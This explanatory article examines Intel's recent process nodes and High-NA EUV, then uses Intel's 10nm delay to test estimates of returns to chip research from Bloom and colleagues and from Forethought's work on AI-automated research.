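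Intel's largest remaining gap with TSMC is in production volume. Shilov's July report puts 18A production at up to 15,000 wafers a month "at both sites", which could mean 15,000 or 30,000 in total. TSMC reached 50,000 a month within six months at both 7nm and 5nm. Zinsner said in July that 18A output had grown by more than half in one quarter and was about 25 per cent above target, so Shilov's figure is probably out of date. According to Zinsner, Intel's capital spending in the United States from 2021 to 2026 is approaching $100 billion, but money alone cannot close the gap, because outside customers still have to trust a new process enough to design chips for it.

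### 14A and the next lithography machine

Intel intends to win those customers with its next node, 14A. In October 2026 it released version 0.9 of the design kit, which contains the rules and models that customers need to start designing products. Intel plans risk production for its own products in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028, but the BlueFin analysts expect volume production in 2029. 中财网 reports that Tesla has chosen 14A for a large factory project, though the agreement isn't final. Blackwood notes that Intel named no new outside high-volume customer in its third-quarter results.

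At a Deutsche Bank conference in August 2026, Zinsner said that defects on 14A were falling faster than on any earlier node and that "we have not seen this performance since 22nm", the last node Intel delivered on its two-year schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that the remark compares how fast defects are falling, so 14A could still have more of them than 22nm had at the same stage. It adds that inspection tools have changed in 16 years and that Intel may no longer count the same things as defects.

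A fast fall in defect density can also reflect a high starting point. A process that goes from 8 defects per square centimetre to 2 in a year has improved faster than one that goes from 1 to 0.5, but it still has too many defects for most products. Tan said in July that 14A had a better defect density than 18A did at the same point of development, which is more informative because it compares levels rather than rates of improvement. But 18A yields were poor in early 2025, so being ahead of it is a modest standard. Intel's assurances have also been wrong before, as when it said in 2017 that its 10nm process was on track.

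Intel bought high-numerical-aperture (High-NA) EUV machines for its 14A process. They use the same 13.5nm light as ordinary EUV machines but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With a k1 of 0.35, the half-pitch falls from 14.3nm to 8.6nm (0.35 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55), so one exposure can print lines at a pitch of 17nm instead of 29nm.

The wider cone of light cuts the depth over which the image stays sharp to 36 per cent of its former value, because that depth shrinks with the square of the aperture. The wafer therefore has to be flatter and the coating thinner. The optics also shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, so one exposure covers about 430 square millimetres, half the usual area. A larger chip has to be stitched together from two exposures. This is less of a problem for Intel, which now builds its processors from small pieces, than for customers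 who want very large AI chips.

Each high-aperture EUV machine costs almost $400 million. If that is twice the price of an ordinary EUV machine and both process the same number of wafers, then one high-aperture exposure costs about as much as two ordinary ones. Replacing two exposures would avoid only the extra etching and the alignment errors between masks, while replacing three would also reduce the cost of machine time. Whether the purchase pays off therefore depends on how many layers need three or more exposures.

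Intel installed the first production high-aperture EUV machine in 2024 and was making chips with the technology by July 2026. TSMC decided that its A16 and A14 processes could do without it. This reverses the order of adoption for the first EUV machines, which TSMC put into volume production years before Intel did. Intel also has a fallback that it lacked at 10nm. It said in 2025 that customers' designs for 14A would work whether it printed the critical layers with high-aperture machines or with several ordinary EUV exposures.

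The early purchase has not yet given Intel a visible advantage. Intel had 18A in volume production before it was making chips with the new machines, so its recovery cannot be due to them. In October 2026 Intel was still working with ASML to get the technology ready. Backside power is a better test of moving early, because chips that use it are already on sale. Intel introduced it before TSMC and reached a yield of 70 per cent about a year after volume production began, but the lead has brought Intel few outside orders so far.

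## What one firm's failure does to estimates of research returns

In 2018 Intel postponed its new process again, while TSMC brought one into volume production with about a fifth of Intel's research budget. An economist who judged the returns to chip research by Intel's record that year would have reached a much lower estimate than one who used TSMC's. The difference also matters to forecasters who use such estimates to predict how fast computing would improve if AI systems did the research.

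### Dividing growth by researchers

The best-known estimate comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper by four economists. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can improve a technology by the same percentage every year. To test that assumption, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. For that wage, they used the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree.

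*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, uses Moore's law to measure growth in chips. The number of transistors on a processor has doubled about every two years, which is 35 per cent a year compounded continuously (ln 2 ÷ 2 = 0.35), or 41 per cent compounded annually. The paper holds growth at 35 per cent from 1971 to 2014. Research effort, measured in effective researchers, rose 18-fold over those years, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year on average. The journal version, published in 2020, gives the same 18-fold figure.

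Productivity by this definition can fall even if each new idea takes no more work than before. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives the example of a cook who invents one recipe a year. The collection grows by 10 per cent a year when it has ten recipes and by 1 per cent when it has a hundred, though inventing a recipe is as easy as before. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. Chip buyers have come to expect exponential growth, so it is worth measuring how much research it takes.

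How far productivity fell depends on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues collected data on 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and added up the spending in several ways:

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
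| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD only (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% |

The narrow count weights each company's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. The broad count includes all research spending by chip companies, and uses patents only to estimate the relevant share of research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung.

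The patent weights also help answer the objection that chip researchers work on things other than transistor counts. What's New Under the Sun points out that for this to explain the whole fall, the share of research devoted to fitting in more transistors would have had to drop from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent, which its author finds hard to believe. Something close to this did happen at Intel, where the share of patents concerning semiconductors fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. But the narrow count already corrects for such changes and still shows an 8-fold fall for the industry.

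### Why the Intel figure is so large

The 347-fold fall mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it accounted for 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending. Every row of the table uses the same growth rate of 35 per cent, so the Intel row divides the whole industry's progress by one company's research. For 1971, this credits Intel's few researchers with progress that depended on the other 99.6 per cent of the spending.

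On the narrow count, the industry's research effort rose 8-fold and Intel's rose 347-fold, so Intel's share of the total rose about 43-fold (347 ÷ 8). Even if the industry's research productivity had stayed constant, that rise in share would have appeared in the Intel row as a 43-fold fall in productivity. Only the remaining factor of 8 relates to ideas getting harder to find.

The Intel row doesn't show the effect of the 10nm delay either. The data end in 2014, when Intel still led the industry and had just started 14nm production. Extending the row to 2019 would not show the effect, because the row uses the growth rate of Moore's law instead of Intel's own.

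Bloom and colleagues include the row to test their result and use the 18-fold figure in their summary. But that figure also depends on which companies they count. An earlier conference draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* gave a 78-fold fall in research productivity for the industry and a 1,265-fold fall for Intel. It put Intel's share of the industry's research in 1971 at 2.7 per cent, because it still left out large companies such as AT&T and IBM. Including them raised the estimate of the industry's research in 1971, and so lowered the estimated growth in research since then. Together with the new patent weights, this reduced the measured fall in productivity by a factor of more than four.

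Nintil, a blog on science and technology, published a reanalysis of the paper's data that raised the question of whether ideas are getting harder to find or "some companies are getting worse at it". Intel had by far the largest research budget in the data, and it increased its spending 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015, while AMD's rose 2.4-fold. But Intel alone cannot be responsible for the result, because TSMC and the toolmakers also increased their combined research effort about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015.

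This 8-fold rise matches the narrow estimate partly by coincidence, although Nintil sees it as confirmation. The narrow estimate covers 43 years, which works out at 4.8 per cent a year, while the TSMC calculation covers only 20, or 10.5 per cent a year. TSMC was also still a small company in 1995, so dividing the whole industry's progress by the research of TSMC and its suppliers exaggerates the fall in productivity, though less severely than the same method does for Intel.

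### What the 10nm delay does to the measurement

To see the effect of the delay, one has to use Intel's own growth rate. Intel aimed to increase transistor density 2.7-fold between the 14nm process of 2014 and the 10nm process planned for 2016. The continuous growth rate is the logarithm of the gain divided by the number of years:

- as planned: ln 2.7 ÷ 2 = 50 per cent a year
- as delivered: ln 2.7 ÷ 5 = 20 per cent a year

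With the same research effort each year, the delay alone cuts measured research productivity by a factor of 2.5. The process has the same density with or without the delay, and the researchers may have had equally good ideas, since a lack of ideas and a manufacturing fault that takes three years to fix can produce the same measured decline.

Comparing Intel's performance with its plan exaggerates the change, because the plan called for faster progress than Intel had recently achieved. Density growth fell from about 30 per cent a year at 14nm to 20 per cent at the next node. Intel's research spending was about a quarter higher in 2016–2020 than in 2011–2015. If skilled wages rose at their 1995 to 2015 average, about 3.3 per cent a year by Nintil's figures, Intel's research effort rose by about 6 per cent. On this basis, measured research productivity fell by a factor of about 1.6 from one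 node to the next.

The result also depends heavily on the dates. Intel brought no new process into volume production between 2014 and 2018, so a measurement over those years would put its research productivity at zero, while one from 2018 to 2019 would show density growing at 99 per cent a year. New nodes arrive in large jumps, so a period that begins or ends just before a jump is a poor guide to the long-run rate. Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem by using a 43-year average, which a three-year delay at one company would hardly change.

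### Why the leading edge can keep moving

When Intel was late, its customers could still buy better chips from other companies. Suppose each company has a 60 per cent chance of getting a new node into production on time, and the chances are independent. With four companies, the chance that all of them are late is 0.4⁴, or under 3 per cent. At least one is therefore on time about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if there were only one company.

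The difference grows over several nodes. If the outcome at each node is independent of the others, four companies have an 88 per cent chance of keeping the leading edge on schedule for five nodes in a row (0.974⁵), compared with 8 per cent for a lone company (0.6⁵). The industry can look reliable even if no single company is, because a different company can be on time at each node. But this requires a company that falls behind to stay in business and start the next node on equal terms, which GlobalFoundries could not afford to do.

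The chances are not really independent. Chipmakers buy machines from the same suppliers and face the same physics. When EUV light sources were too dim, they were too dim for everyone. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of an obstacle that makes every company late. If there is no such obstacle, each company succeeds with a probability of 86 per cent, so its overall chance is still 60 per cent (0.7 × 0.86):

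| Number of companies | At least one on time, independent chances | At least one on time, with a possible shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 70% |

Having more companies protects the industry against one company's bad decisions. When they all face the same obstacle, adding companies soon stops helping, and it offers no protection if none of them can solve the problem.

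In the same example, an outsider with no news yet would put the chance of a shared obstacle at 30 per cent. If one company turns out to be late, the chance rises to 75 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.4), because a shared obstacle would make every company late and individual mistakes are assumed to be less common. If another company then turns out to be on time, the chance drops to zero. Intel's delay therefore looked like a sign of physical limits only to people who had not yet seen TSMC's 7nm process.

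Real obstacles are less absolute than this one, and companies can work around them. TSMC avoided quadruple-patterned wires by accepting a looser pitch, so its success shows that the density was achievable, but not that Intel's method could have worked.

TSMC kept advancing the leading edge, though more slowly than the pace of Moore's law. The highest transistor density in volume production grew by 25 per cent a year, from 37.5 million per square millimetre at Intel in 2014 to about 164 million in TSMC's 5nm process in 2020 (1.8 times the density of its 7nm process). Intel's density grew by 16 per cent a year over the same period.

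Having several companies try the same step also takes more research. If each does one unit of research on a node, four companies use four units for a 97 per cent chance that at least one is on time, or 0.24 per unit. A lone company gets 0.60 per unit. An industry with four companies is far more dependable, but its measured research productivity is lower because much of the work overlaps.

Bloom and colleagues test how much such duplication might matter. Their main calculation assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. An alternative version raises research effort to the power of 0.75, so that twice as many researchers produce only about 1.7 times as many ideas. The annual fall in research productivity for chips then shrinks from 6.8 to 5.1 per cent, or from an 18-fold to a 9-fold fall over 43 years. Duplication could therefore explain a good part of the fall, but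 not all of it.

### Whose research to count

Estimates of the returns to chip research would be too pessimistic if based only on Intel, whose delay is little evidence of what the rest of the industry could do with its money, and too optimistic if based only on TSMC. In 2013 nobody could be sure which company's plan would work, so an investor funding another chipmaker's research would have had to expect roughly the average result, including the chance of ending up like GlobalFoundries.

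Data on surviving companies can cause the same error. Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity across American listed companies, using sales growth as a sign of innovation. In their main sample they dropped any decade in which a company's sales shrank. They reasoned, correctly, that innovation cannot have caused the decline, but the company still paid for research in that decade. As a check, they kept such companies and treated their growth as 1 per cent a year. This increased the sample from 469 to 986 companies but changed the fall in research productivity over three decades only from 9.2-fold to 7.9-fold. The exclusion therefore has little effect on their result, though the test still leaves out companies that disappeared.

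An estimate based on progress at the leading edge can still understate the cost if it leaves out the companies that failed to get there. If four companies each spend $3 billion on a node and one succeeds, the node cost the industry $12 billion. Intel and TSMC together spent $16.3 billion on research in 2018. Dividing progress at the leading edge by TSMC's $2.8 billion alone, rather than the combined total, would make research look almost six times as productive. However, much of Intel's money went on designing processors, which a fair total would exclude.

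TSMC benefited from the EUV research that Intel helped to fund at ASML, so at least part of Intel's spending belongs among the costs of TSMC's progress. Bloom and colleagues include companies that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, to avoid biasing the trend. If failed companies are missing mainly from the early years, the estimates understate early research effort and overstate both its growth and the fall in research productivity.

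### A delay or a lower growth rate

An economist who saw Intel's growth fall to 20 per cent a year might project that rate into the future. But a company that loses three years and then recovers its old pace is in a very different position from one that has slowed down for good. Over 20 years, starting from the same process:

| What happens | Increase in density over 20 years |
|---|---|
| 35 per cent a year throughout | 1,097-fold |
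| Three years lost, 35 per cent a year otherwise | 384-fold |
| 20 per cent a year throughout | 55-fold |

The three-year delay leaves density at about a third of the original trend. Treating the lower rate as permanent leaves it at a twentieth.

But it would also have been wrong to assume that Intel would fully return to its old pace, because the whole industry had slowed. Intel's density grew by only about 15 per cent a year from 2019 to 2025, and TSMC's grew barely faster. No one could have separated the temporary delay from the wider slowdown using a single company's figures from 2014 to 2019.

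### Forethought's estimate for AI-run chip research

Some researchers on the future of AI use the returns to chip research to study what would happen if AI systems did that research. Better chips would run more and better AI systems, which would design better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, says that each doubling of hardware research has historically led to about five doublings of computing per dollar.

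The figure comes from a 2023 report by Tom Davidson. *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, gives his estimate as 5.2 doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The estimate is based on data from 2006 to 2022 on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI systems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that computing per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Together, these figures imply that cumulative research doubled about every 13 years. The choice of chips also matters, since computing per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the best GPUs at any given time and every 2.07 years for those typically used in AI research.

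The estimate that each doubling of research effort yields roughly five doublings of chip density describes much the same history as the finding that research productivity has fallen. Bloom and colleagues calculate that density grew by 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent, and those rates imply the five doublings. For the American economy as a whole, they find that research productivity falls 3.4 times as fast as technology improves, so a doubling of research produces about 0.3 doublings of technology. Chip research therefore has unusually good returns. Its productivity fell so fast because companies kept adding researchers.

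In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define r as the number of times a technology doubles in quality when cumulative research doubles. They count research cumulatively because today's chips build on all the earlier work. The number matters because, if AI does the research and the amount it can do each year is proportional to the chips' quality, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

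Each time cumulative research doubles, chips become 2ʳ times as good, so AI does 2ʳ times as much research per year. The next doubling requires twice as much research as the last one, so it takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ times as long. If r is 3, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, each takes 15 per cent longer, so progress slows.

Davidson and colleagues then adjust the historical figure:

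1. They start with about 5 for all inputs to hardware research.
2. They assume that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, which gives about 3 for thinking alone.
3. They double this to about 6, because better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI.
4. They reduce it to about 4, because returns fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.
5. They reduce it further for the physical limits of current chip technology, without giving a number, but still expect it to be comfortably above 1.

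They estimate a very roughly 65 per cent chance that this feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

Intel's delay can hardly have affected the growth side of this estimate, because Nvidia and AMD, which design most GPUs, have them made by TSMC and other foundries. Computing per dollar also kept rising during Intel's worst years. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, which came out in 2016. TSMC made both chips, but its transistor density rose only about 6-fold between the two processes it used for them, so most of the gain must have come from other sources, such as better chip designs.

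Still, an analyst who had drawn on Intel's experience would have arrived at a lower number. These are the returns under several assumptions, before the other adjustments that Davidson and colleagues make:

| Basis of the estimate | Doublings per doubling of all research | For thinking alone (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's figure | 5 | 3 |
| Bloom and colleagues, narrow count | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Bloom and colleagues, broad count | 4.6 | 2.8 |
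| Bloom and colleagues, Intel's research only | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Forethought's figure, growth cut 2.5-fold as at 10nm | 2 | 1.2 |
| Intel's research only, growth cut 2.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The rows based on Bloom and colleagues divide 35 per cent by the growth of research effort, and they concern transistors rather than computing per dollar, so the comparison is approximate. The return falls below 1 only when the calculation uses both Intel's research spending and Intel's delay. That calculation makes two of the errors described above, because it credits the industry's early progress to Intel's small budget and treats one company's delay as the pace of the whole industry.

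Intel's failure is therefore a poor reason to reject Forethought's figure, but the figure is very uncertain for other reasons. *GATE* allows for about a tenfold error in either direction in the parameter it derives from this estimate, and a tenfold lower return would be 0.5. Forethought also applies a historical average to the future, although the growth rate of transistor density has roughly halved since the years on which Moore's law is based. Slower growth lowers r unless research effort has slowed as well.

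The 10nm case is more useful for judging the assumption that thinking accounts for 60 per cent of the inputs. Multiplying by 0.6 assumes that more thinking keeps helping even if the number of experiments stays the same. According to Gelsinger, Intel had enough inventions and got stuck integrating them. AI researchers could plan better experiments and analyse the results faster, but they would still have to wait months for test wafers. If such experiments are the bottleneck, the return to thinking alone could be well below 3.

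Forethought allows for delays, estimating that it takes months to bring new technology into chip factories and many months to print a stock of new chips, and it expects AI to shorten these times. A new process node seems to take longer, since Intel's 14nm took three years to go from design rules to production. New chip designs can reach the factory much faster than new nodes, and they contribute a large part of the gain in computing per dollar.

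Automation could also make the companies' mistakes less independent. If TSMC, Intel and Samsung all relied on the same AI system to choose their next process, they might all make the same bad bet. In the example above, the chance that at least one is on time would then be closer to 70 per cent than to 97. Separate systems, or managers who overrule them in different ways, would preserve some of the protection against all three being late.

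Later work on AI-run research must still account for the falling productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites computer hardware as one of the fields where steady progress has required ever more research, though it concludes that automation could overcome these diminishing returns. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors at once, where progress in one helps the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Chip research doesn't have to sustain the acceleration by itself in such a model, so the exact value of its return matters less than in Forethought's chip-only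 loop.
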